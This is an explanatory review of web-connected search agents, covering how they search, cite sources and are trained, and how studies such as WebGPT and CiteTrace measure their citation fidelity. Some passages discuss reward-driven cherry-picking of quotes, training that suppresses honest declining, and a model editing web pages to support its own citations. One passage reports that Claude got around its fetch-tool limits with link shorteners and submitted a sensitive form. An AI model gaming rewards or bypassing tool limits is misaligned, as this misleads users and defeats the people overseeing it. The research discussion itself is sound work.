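# Open questions in making web-connected language models reliable, and the remedies not yet tried

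## How a language model answers from the web

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, opens web pages and writes an answer from what it finds, usually with links to its sources. ChatGPT and Claude work this way when a question depends on recent or local facts. An older design, retrieval-augmented generation, runs a single search and gives the model the results along with the question. A search agent searches several times, because what it reads can suggest the next query.

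The extra rounds help. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, gave ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Repeated searching raised average accuracy by 10 percentage points over answering from memory, while a single retrieval raised it by less than one. Even so, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right, and five people with a search engine and no time limit averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. (The marking was strict: several of the eight options could be right, and a model had to pick exactly the right set.)

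### One question, step by step

Suppose a driver asks how long she has to appeal a parking ticket in Eastmere, an invented town. The answer, 30 days, appears near the bottom of a long page on the town's website. The limit used to be 21 days, and an old newspaper article and half a dozen motoring sites still give that figure.

The model may not search at all. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, lists recent events and current prices as things Claude looks up, and established facts as things it answers directly. But a fact that seems established, such as a parking rule, can change. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of their questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all of them. Skipping the search is not always a mistake. Of the seven models that skipped often enough to measure, six tended to skip on questions that were easier for them.

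If the agent does search, it has to write queries, often several at once. "Eastmere parking" is too vague, "parking ticket appeal deadline" omits the town, and three rewordings of one phrase waste two searches. *QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one of these faults in 47% of 1,992 batches of queries from WebSailor-32B, an open search agent. The agent answered correctly in 27% of runs without a faulty batch (11 of 41) and in 6% of the others (16 of 259). Hard questions probably produce both bad queries and wrong answers, so this gap may overstate the effect of bad queries. But adding one model to rewrite the queries and another to filter the results raised WebSailor's scores on four benchmarks by about a third on average, so bad queries do seem to cause some of the wrong answers.

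The search engine returns a ranked list, each entry with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The results of all the searches for one question make up the retrieved pool. The town's page may be missing from the pool or ranked below the motoring sites that repeat the old figure. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, planted paraphrased copies of a false claim in a Wikipedia collection and counted how often three search agents still retrieved the passage with the right answer. The agents retrieved it in 53–72% of runs with one planted copy and in 20–31% with eight. An agent can also give up too soon. *SciExplore* (2026) describes one that was looking for mutations in a particular gene, saw no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no evidence existed.

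A search snippet such as "you have 21 days to appeal" can look like a complete answer when it isn't. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) therefore instructs its agent not to answer from search results alone.

An agent that opens a page may read only part of it. The agents trained in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) see only the first 10,000 characters of a page. To read further, they call a find tool that matches keywords literally, so an agent that searches the Eastmere page for "appeal" will miss the deadline if the town wrote "contest". The agent in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead saw the headings of each page and could fetch one section at a time. It could also restrict its searches to titles, headings or dates. Together, these features cut the text the agent processed by 21–51%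 compared with the best whole-page agents, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

The agent then chooses which passages to use. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the model. This reduces how much the model has to read, but if the filter removes a paragraph it should have kept, that paragraph never reaches the model. An agent can also find the right page but take the wrong number from it, such as a 14-day discount for early payment. *SGR-Bench* (2026) separates such misreadings from cases where the agent reads a figure correctly but applies the wrong definition or time window to it.

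The model can make further errors when it writes the answer. It can add a detail that no passage supports, or answer an easier question than the one asked, such as explaining how to appeal when the driver wanted to know the deadline. It may also answer without using the pages at all. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) records runs in which a model names the right answer before any retrieved text contains it, which suggests that the answer came from memory.

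Finally, the answer includes citations, which OpenAI's developer documentation describes as annotations that link a stretch of the answer to a web address. A separate list, often longer, gives every page the model consulted. Anthropic's tool also returns up to 150 characters of the cited text, which can be too short to confirm everything in the answer. In its worked example, the answer gives the date and town of the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth, but the excerpt breaks off before mentioning a town, so a reader who wants to check the town has to open the page.

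*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) describes two kinds of bad citation. The agent may cite a page that it retrieved but that does not support the claim, or it may invent a plausible address or source name that appears nowhere in its results. In Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search*, Maarten de Rijke, who studies information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, says that models often write first and look for evidence afterwards. This may be part of the problem. Some training data is also made in this order. For *QUEST* (2026), a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, inserted citations into finished answers using a record of the pages visited. Those answers then became training examples.

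To find which step caused each error, Liu and colleagues reran every failed question with search turned off and gave the model the correct government page. They attributed the error to comprehension if the model still failed, and otherwise checked the log of the original run. Averaged over the ten models, 34.5% of errors came from not searching and 37.6% from searching without retrieving the right page. In most of the remaining errors, the agent had retrieved the page but still answered wrongly. The 37.6% may be somewhat too high, because a run counted as a retrieval failure whenever one particular address was missing, even if another page in the pool contained the same fact.

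These shares also don't carry over to other tasks. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classified 3,273 errors made by agents that searched document collections instead of the web. Of these errors, 36% came from picking the wrong document, 23% from picking the wrong page of the right document, and 29% from giving a wrong answer after finding the right page.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that false statements made partway through a long research task carry over into later steps, and that a grader who reads only the final report misses where they began. *SearchAuditor* (2026) therefore labels each failed run by the earliest error that led to the failure.

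### Prompting a model and training one

The simplest way to build a search agent is to tell a general-purpose model that it has a search tool. A program around the model checks its output for a search request, runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and lets the model continue. Developers can set this up with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by adding one setting. According to Anthropic's guide, a developer's standing instructions can make Claude search more or less readily.

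*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompting is often not enough, because a model may never have learned how to work with a search engine. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In practice the two methods overlap, since a company can train a model to browse before any customer prompts it. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that was trained with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks and learned to search, click and scroll.

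Training often starts with imitation. People answer questions in a browser, software records every query, click and quotation, and the model learns to predict the next action from what was on the screen. This teaches it the format of the tools and the demonstrators' habits, both good and bad, but does not directly train it to give better answers than theirs. WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 browsing model, began with human demonstrations. QUEST imitated another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and kept only the runs whose answers scored above a threshold.

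To go beyond imitation, the trainer needs a score for answers that nobody demonstrated. Long answers have no single correct wording, so one option is a reward model. People look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a second model learns from thousands of such choices to give any answer a number. In the version that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer:

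P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. The trainer can use the score in reinforcement learning, or have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favor the answers raters are predicted to prefer, and the raters could judge only by what they were able to check.

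For questions with a short, known answer, the trainer can do without raters. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Jin and colleagues gave 1 if it matched the reference answer exactly and 0 if it did not, and this alone took Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 41% above their retrieval-augmented baselines in relative terms. (They left the retrieved text out of the update, since the model had not written it.)

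GRPO, one of the algorithms tried, samples a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the steps in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the incorrect ones.

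That sum does not depend on how the agent reached its answer. A lucky guess earns the full +1.7, and an honest "I could not find this" gets the same −0.6 as a confident falsehood. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of scoring by training Qwen2.5-7B with an exact-match reward and testing it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the collection, where the right response is to decline. Within 100 training steps, the share of questions the model declined fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. OpenAI reported a similar tendency in its deep research model, which scored 63% on the ambiguous questions of a bias test because it seldom chose "unknown". In its system card, OpenAI did not attribute this to any one part of the training.

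A trainer can make the reward more detailed. Zhang and colleagues split each training question into the separate facts needed for a full solution. A judge model (a language model that grades other models' output) checked whether the cited pages supported each fact, and correct answers received a higher reward when more of the facts were supported. On BrowseComp, a hard test of web search, their larger model scored 24.8%, against 18.9% for the same model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. When the model had room for only half as much text, the gain shrank to about two points. A trainer can also reward an agent for finding useful evidence. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), this mainly changes what the agent finds, and how it uses the evidence remains a separate question.

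### Five things "reliable" can mean

The driver in Eastmere might want any of five things from a reliable answer.

- The answer is true. The limit really is 30 days.
- The citation is faithful: the linked page states what the answer attributes to it. Citation fidelity is the degree to which this holds.
- The source is suitable, meaning the right kind of page for the question. For a parking rule that is the town's own site, for a medical question perhaps a health agency's.
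- The confidence is honest. Some models write a probability of being right next to an answer, their stated confidence. With good calibration, about 80% of the answers marked "80%" turn out right.
- The answer is free of slant. It does not tilt with the opinion built into the question's wording (the question stance), with whichever countries or parties dominate the search results, or with leanings the model picked up in training.

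Whether an answer is true is separate from whether its cited source supports it. Suppose a user asks about a council's parking deadline, which is 30 days. If the agent replies "You have 21 days" and links to a motoring site that gives that figure, the citation is faithful but the answer is false. If it replies "30 days" and links to the council's home page, which has nothing on parking, the answer is true but the source doesn't support it.

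Liu and colleagues also measured what share of each model's cited links led to government sites, and the most accurate model was not the best sourced by this measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, first in accuracy, was in the lower group at 63–65%, while GPT-5.4-mini, seventh in accuracy, was in the upper group at 69–71%. The differences are small, and the comparison covers only ten models.

Making these answers reliable is a problem of training and oversight as well as search. A supervisor who cannot check every claim has to reward something easier to check, such as a matching final answer or a convincing reference, and the model learns to produce that instead.

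## WebGPT in 2021 and the questions its authors left open

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained further to use a text-only web browser. Nakano and colleagues ran into many of the problems that researchers still study in today's far more capable search agents, and they suggested remedies for several of them.

### The browser and the training data

At each step, WebGPT received a written summary containing the question, the part of the page on screen and its past actions. It had to reply with one command, which could send a query to Microsoft's Bing, click a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. The model had no other memory, so anything missing from the summary was lost by the next step.

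When WebGPT quoted a passage, the browser saved it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop or reached a limit on actions (100 in the tests) or on the total length of its quotes. The model then wrote its answer using only the question and the saved quotes. The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora, where the model might have found ready-made answers to copy.

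Fifty-six freelance contractors, most of them with a university degree, produced the training data. They recorded 6,209 demonstrations of answering a question in the browser, at about 15 minutes each, and made 21,548 comparisons between two of the model's answers, at about 10 minutes each, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours. Five of the contractors supplied about half of the data. More than 90% of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

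The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then tried two ways of using the reward model. Raters preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time. They preferred answers chosen by best-of-64 selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of 64 answers, 68% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little further benefit, so the final system used selection without reinforcement learning. One explanation the researchers offer for selection's advantage is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge with hindsight what it found there.

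### What WebGPT got right and wrong

On new ELI5 questions, raters preferred the largest WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators should score around 50%, so training with human comparisons probably helped. In a second test, the researchers removed the citations and hired new raters, who received only brief instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

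The 69% figure is the less informative one, as Nakano and colleagues argue. Raters had a hard time checking facts without references. Many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort answers, and the people asking want an original, simplified explanation, which the raters were not told to look for.

Both figures measure what raters liked. To measure truth, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The reply "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people.

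Nakano and colleagues divide a model's false statements into two kinds. Imitative falsehoods are those that the training objective encourages. If many web pages say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model trained to predict web text will learn to say so too, and more training on similar text will not correct it. Non-imitative falsehoods are failures to meet the training objective, such as invented but plausible details or garbled paraphrases.

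The TruthfulQA results suggest that WebGPT produced fewer imitative falsehoods than GPT-3. On the mirror question, GPT-3 gave the superstition in one of the two setups tested, while WebGPT said you might cut yourself and annoy people. The evidence on non-imitative falsehoods is weaker because the researchers did not test for them directly, as labelers had trouble spotting subtle inventions. They believed WebGPT produced fewer of these than GPT-3, and that most of the rest were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

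WebGPT did badly on another TruthfulQA question, which asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. Drawing on an unreliable page, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". GPT-3 declined to comment on the same question. The researchers chose this example by hand to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happened.

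### Who decides that a source is trustworthy?

The contractors who compared answers followed a fixed procedure. For each answer, they read the references, rated the trustworthiness of those the answer relied on, and marked how well each claim was supported and whether it was relevant. They then compared the two answers on several qualities and chose the more useful one overall. The instructions suggested weighing these points, the most important first:

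1. whether the answer contained unsupported information
2. whether it answered the core question
3. whether it added other helpful information
4. whether it was coherent and free of citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contained

A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or if a reliable reference backed it up. Contractors did not have to research whether the claim was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be too difficult and subjective. Checking a claim against a quoted passage is quicker, and people can agree on the result more easily. Even so, two labelers agreed on which answer was better only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices.

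The procedure depends on what "reliable" means. The researchers set detailed standards in a separate instruction document, but described them as difficult judgment calls that not everyone would accept. In its post announcing WebGPT, OpenAI listed other unsettled questions, such as which claims are too obvious to need a source and how to weigh accuracy against coherence. It proposed research across disciplines to develop criteria that are both sound and practical enough to train on.

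WebGPT did not seem to learn much from the standards it was given, perhaps because the researchers trained the reward model only on the final verdicts (better, worse or equal). If a labeler rejected an answer because it relied on a poor website, the reward model learned only that the answer had lost. It had to infer from thousands of other comparisons whether the problem was the website, the wording or something else.

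The researchers tried training the reward model to also predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The result may be only weak evidence against the idea. For most of the project, labelers had to fill in the detailed ratings on only 10% of comparisons and could skip them on the rest, so there may have been too few to learn from.

### Why rewarding convincing references invites cherry-picking

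A labeler saw the question, the answer and the quoted passages, but not the pages WebGPT had read and did not quote. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal supplement helps with sleep, and WebGPT opens ten pages, of which eight report no effect and two report a benefit. It could quote a fair selection and say the supplement probably doesn't work, or quote only the two favorable pages and say it works.

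The one-sided answer would score well under the labelers' rules because a passage supports every claim, the answer is direct, and nothing in it is irrelevant. The fair answer might score lower, since explaining a disagreement takes more claims that need support. Because the reward depends only on the answer and its quotes, a model can raise its score by choosing more persuasive quotes, whether or not they represent what it read.

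Selecting the best of many answers makes it more likely that the chosen answer relies on one-sided quotes. Suppose one attempt in twenty produces an unusually convincing but one-sided set of quotes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 will do so is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The reward model may then pick that answer, even if the model that wrote it had no intention to mislead.

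Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more difficult or subjective questions. OpenAI concluded that citations would eventually not be enough for people to judge an answer's accuracy. It proposed debate as a remedy, with models looking for evidence both for and against a claim.

The WebGPT paper's evidence that the model was already cherry-picking is weaker than its argument that models could learn to. It cites the model's habit of accepting the assumptions built into questions as an early sign, but that habit has a simpler explanation. A loaded question can lead to a loaded search query, which returns mostly one-sided pages. A model that quoted those pages fairly would still give a one-sided answer. To tell cherry-picking from one-sided search results, someone would have to compare the quotes in each answer with everything the model had read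 before writing it. The paper notes that the browsing process is open to inspection but doesn't report this comparison.

### Training on questions chosen to cause failures

Nakano and colleagues suspected that WebGPT relied on a page about the power of wishes because its training questions were too different from those in TruthfulQA. If ordinary ELI5 questions mostly lead to decent pages, a model can do well in training by relying on whatever Bing ranks highly. This would rarely hurt its answers until it was given a question for which the prominent pages repeat a myth.

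The WebGPT researchers proposed training on adversarially selected questions, which are chosen because the model is likely to get them wrong. They did not specify a procedure. One version would be to collect questions that the current model answers from bad pages, ask labelers to compare its answers, retrain the model and look for new failures. The researchers warned that labelers' judgments of sources would need close attention. A page that misleads the model may also mislead the labeler, and training would then reward the mistake it was meant to remove.

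*Search Self-play* (2025) takes up parts of this idea. One language model both writes increasingly difficult questions and tries to answer them by searching. To stop the question writer from winning with impossible questions, the system checks whether the solver can answer from the pages that the writer retrieved. The adversarial questions are meant to be hard to solve, and the check treats the writer's pages as good evidence. A question can be very hard because answering it takes several searches, even if every page involved is trustworthy. Practice on such questions may therefore make an agent better at finding information without making it better at rejecting bad pages.

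*SearchMaster* (2026) raises a related objection to Dr. Zero, a system that rates questions by how often the solver answers them correctly. That rate does not show whether a question requires real searching or only a quick lookup. It also would not show whether the solver failed because it relied on a bad source.

Yang and colleagues change the pages instead of the questions. Eight reworded copies of a false claim overturned 58–73% of the answers that their test models had got right without them. Part of their explanation, which resembles OpenAI's from 2021, is that agents trained on clean collections never learn that a claim can be repeated often without being well supported. They therefore train agents on deliberately altered collections. This is the closest successor to the 2021 proposal, although it deals more with repeated claims than with unsuitable websites.

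Some recent agents still handle unreliable pages poorly. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes documents for each query, to control how trustworthy, relevant and accurate the documents were. Among the 12 systems they tested, several open-weight agents (ones whose trained parameters are public) answered confidently even when the documents contained obvious signs of unreliability.

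As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the original proposal, which was to train a search agent on questions chosen because they lead it to unreliable pages. Researchers could test it fairly simply by training one copy of an agent on such questions and another on the same number of ordinary ones, then comparing the pages that the two cite on new questions. They would need to leave out questions that the agent can answer from memory, because answering that way can make it look better at judging sources than it is. Rousseau and colleagues found that agents answered many questions from one of their two test sets from memory even when every document was false.

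### Three ways to inherit a bias

Nakano and colleagues described three ways bias could enter WebGPT's answers. GPT-3's biases affected what the model searched for and which material it kept. The web pages it summarized reflected existing beliefs and norms, which its answers could reinforce. The question might also contain an assumption that the model accepted. The researchers suggested improving the underlying model and the training objective, and perhaps limiting who could use the system and for what.

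The WebGPT researchers ran a small test of how a question's stance affects the model's answers. For each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, they wrote one skeptical question, one neutral question and one that assumed the false belief was true. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the one assuming the false belief was why the government faked it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. The researchers marked an answer inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main or specific claims.

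At all three model sizes, questions that assumed the false belief tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than the other questions. The researchers called this result suggestive because each model had answered only 20 questions of each type, so two answers could change a rate by ten percentage points.

They also recorded whether each answer affirmed or rejected the false belief. All three models rejected it more often than they affirmed it, and the larger models did so more clearly. The researchers found no clear evidence that the wording of the question changed this. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement in the paper's main text that WebGPT "usually accepts the implicit assumptions made by questions". Their experiment better supports the narrower claim that loaded questions may lead to more factual errors, even when the answer rejects the myth.

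In the second test, the researchers examined the assumptions in the model's answers when the question gave no hint. They collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from the largest imitation-only model. The word "America" or "American" appeared in 20 of them. Only four focused on another named culture (two Croatian, one Vietnamese and one Indian). Eight answers said that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included at least one typically Western detail.

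The reward model gave its highest score to an answer saying that there is no typical *American* wedding. Best-of-64 selection would have chosen that answer from this group and so kept the American assumption.

WebGPT could usually describe a Vietnamese wedding when asked about one specifically, so the information was available to it. Its default to American weddings may have come from GPT-3's training text, the search results, the contractors or the research team, and a test with a single question cannot separate these causes.

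### Trusting readers and live websites

Citations can also make readers trust an answer too much. Nakano and colleagues worried that references gave WebGPT's answers an air of authority, and that this effect would be compounded by automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but readers might be more likely to believe the ones it did make. The researchers proposed telling users about the system's limitations and called for more research, but they did not test how readers behaved.

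Their last concern was that a model might alter the web while learning to use it. If WebGPT could fill in forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then cite the article. Even without a demonstration, the model could discover this by chance during reinforcement learning. The reward model would then give the answer a high score because the reference looked reliable, and training would make the behavior more common.

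WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so OpenAI's researchers considered the risk very low, though they acknowledged that even following a link can have side effects. They argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof that web access is safe, including during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which are meant to catch early any model that exploits its access.

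Models with broader access have since taken broadly similar actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool, though the company found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

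## Whether cited pages support the answer and suit the question

Within two years of WebGPT, several companies offered search engines that wrote answers with links. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four of them, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they followed. The audit did not assess whether the cited pages were suitable, so a fitness company's blog counted the same as a health agency's page if both supported the sentence.

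In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both whether cited pages support the answer and whether they suit the question. Their dataset, CiteTrace, links each question to a model's answer and the text of the pages it cited.

### How CiteTrace scores a citation

The questions came from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people ask each other about subjects such as law, medicine, programming and bicycles. The researchers chose communities where answering well takes expertise and where companies have a reason to influence the answers. They took 400 questions from each, 11,200 in all. In March and April 2026 they put every question to ten models from five companies, with a short instruction to search and answer. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could fetch and score 761,495 of them.

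Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

- **Fidelity.** A judge model compared the text that carried the citation with the text of the page.
- **Suitability.** The judge labeled the page's topic and type, and a table turned the pair into a score. A forum scores 5 for programming and 1 for medicine. A personal blog scores 4 for everyday topics and 1 for medicine.
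- **Purpose.** Another table compared what the user wanted, such as a fact or instructions, with what the page was for. An advertisement scores 1 as a source for a fact.

By this count, 30.6% of citations distort the page, 27.1% come from unsuitable sources and 5.1% have a mismatched purpose. (The 2023 audit's figure of about a quarter is the closest comparison for fidelity, but its questions, systems and graders were different.)

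"Distort" is a loose word for the fidelity failures, because in four-fifths of them the judge could not find the main claim on the page. But a sentence that states the opposite of its source or drops an important qualification scores 3 and passes. If those count as failures too, 38.8% of citations fall short of full support.

A claim may be true even if the cited page does not state it. Asked about the severity of Covid-19, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of infected people did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge marked the claim as fabricated because the page does not contain that figure. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which work out to a survival rate of 99.4%. GPT-5 should have shown the calculation, but it did not make the number up.

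The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On 200 test citations, it gave the same fidelity label as the majority of three human annotators 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The suitability score uses two labels, topic and page type, and the judge matched people on 83.5% of topics and 83.0% of page types. If those errors are independent, both labels are right about 69% of the time, though many wrong labels would not turn a pass into a failure.

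A larger problem is that the suitability score ignores the question. A health agency's page about measles would earn a 5 even if it were cited to answer a question about parking fines. The 27.1% therefore measures whether pages are good sources on their own topics, which is close to, but not the same as, whether they suit the question.

The table also affects comparisons between topics. Seo and colleagues report that 38.3% of citations to medical, legal and financial pages are unsuitable, compared with 21.1% for other pages. Part of this gap arises because the table gives no type of page a score below 3 for shopping, travel, work or everyday life, so citations on those topics can never count as unsuitable.

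### GPT-5 and Claude Haiku fail in opposite ways

Seo and colleagues found that models with faithful citations tended to use worse sources. The last column below gives the share of answers with at least one citation that failed on any of the three scores.

| Model | Citations that distort the page | Citations to unsuitable sources | Answers with a failed citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
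| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

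GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media. For Claude Haiku, the shares were 13% and 32%.

A separate benchmark, *SourceBench*, supports the finding that GPT-5 chooses good sources. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 3,996 pages that twelve systems returned for 100 questions. It graded each page on eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality and how openly the page names its owner. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, almost six points ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers built and checked their grader with only 45 hand-graded pages, so small differences between systems mean little, but GPT-5's lead is fairly large.

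GPT-5 did less well on relevance, which measures whether a page answers the question. It scored 3.9 out of 5, about the same as the top five results of a Google search, while Grok scored 4.3. This suggests one reason for the pattern in CiteTrace. An official page may cover a topic only in general terms, so the model adds details from elsewhere and cites the page anyway. A blog post written to answer the user's exact question may contain a sentence the model can repeat. Neither study tested this explanation.

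Despite this pattern, a model can improve on one quality while losing little of the other. Sonar Reasoning Pro distorted its sources about half as often as Sonar, another Perplexity model, and its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 percentage points higher.

Part of the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude may also come from how Seo and colleagues extracted the text. For OpenAI's models, they scored the last two sentences before each link, which can include a sentence the link was not meant to support. For Claude, they list the "cited_text" field as the unit they used, which in Anthropic's search tool holds a short excerpt from the cited page. If they scored that field, they compared each page with an excerpt from itself, and Claude would pass almost automatically.

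They describe the scored text elsewhere as part of the model's answer, so this may not have happened. Their example of a faithful Claude citation repeats a fitness blog almost word for word, which fits either account. Rescoring only the sentences Claude itself wrote would show which account is right. Until then, Claude's low distortion rate is uncertain.

### Are the failures independent?

If the three kinds of failure were independent, the share of citations failing all three tests would be the product of the separate rates:

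0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271 ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

Seo and colleagues found that 3,174 of 761,495 citations failed in all three ways, which is also 0.42%. They conclude that the failures are independent, but the matching percentages do not establish this. Two kinds of failure can be linked without changing the share of citations that fail in all three ways, if other links cancel the effect.

That seems to have happened here. The researchers also report that 22.2% of citations failed only on fidelity, 19.8% only on suitability and 2.2% only on purpose. By subtraction, about 6.6% failed on both fidelity and suitability, and about 2.2% on both fidelity and purpose. If the failures were independent, the expected figures would be 8.3% and 1.6%.

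Citations therefore fail both the fidelity and suitability tests less often than they would by chance, as the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude would suggest. The same subtraction shows that about 53% of citations failed at least one test, so checking fidelity alone would miss many of them.

### How much depends on the search system?

Seo and colleagues also report that differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variance in citation quality. They suggest that the search system matters more than the model.

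The percentages describe only the differences among the ten models' average scores. Most of the variation is among citations from the same model. The model explains 8.7% of the variation in fidelity and 4.1% in suitability, so the provider accounts for only about 7% of all variation in fidelity and 4% in suitability.

Differences between providers may not come only from their search systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models differently, and the researchers extracted text differently for each provider because the citation formats differ. Models from the same provider can also choose quite different sources. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used the same search tool, but 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were unsuitable, compared with 14.2% of GPT-5 mini's.

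To separate the causes, researchers would have to give different models the same search results, and give one model results from different search systems. Seo and colleagues propose this experiment. Jin and colleagues ran part of it on a small scale for SourceBench, pairing two DeepSeek models with two search tools, Tavily and Gensee. The model without reasoning scored 70.1 for source quality with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee.

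They conclude that good search can replace advanced reasoning and even outperform it. The second claim rests on a lead of 0.2 points. Applying the paper's stated weights to its eight component grades instead puts the reasoning model ahead of the better search tool, 85.6 to 85.4. One of the five authors also works for the company that makes Gensee. The results suggest that a better search tool and a reasoning model can each improve the choice of sources, but that the gains do not necessarily add together when both are used.

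### How many people see a bad citation?

Seo and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation. Elsewhere in the paper they give 90%, but none of their tables shows that as the maximum. Their results support the higher number, but as a share of answers rather than users. The share of answers with at least one failed citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, and averaged 88% across the ten models.

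These shares depend heavily on how many links an answer contains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distorted 13.1% of its sources and averaged 12.7 scored citations per answer. If its errors were spread at random, about 83% of its answers would contain one:

1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 0.83

The actual share was 62.9%, so the errors were concentrated in some of the answers. An answer with one bad link among thirteen may also be less misleading than one whose only link is bad.

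About 40% of the citations have no score, mostly because Seo and colleagues could not download the page. Downloads failed for 68% of forum pages, 55% of blog and social media pages, 33% of government and nonprofit pages and 20% of news pages. They call their citation failure rates lower bounds because the unscored pages include many forums and blogs, which are often poor sources.

That is reasonable for medicine and law, but forums score well for programming. About a quarter of the addresses that failed led to PDFs or office documents. The missing PDFs were often research papers or official reports, so leaving them out makes the sources look worse than they were. It is unknown whether the omissions make fidelity look better or worse. The overall distortion rate would be 18% if every unscored citation were faithful and 58% if none were.

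Some cited pages no longer existed. GPT-5 cited a US government climate assessment whose website had gone offline in June 2025. For most models, between 2% and 5% of citations led to unreachable pages, but for Google's two models the share was over 14%.

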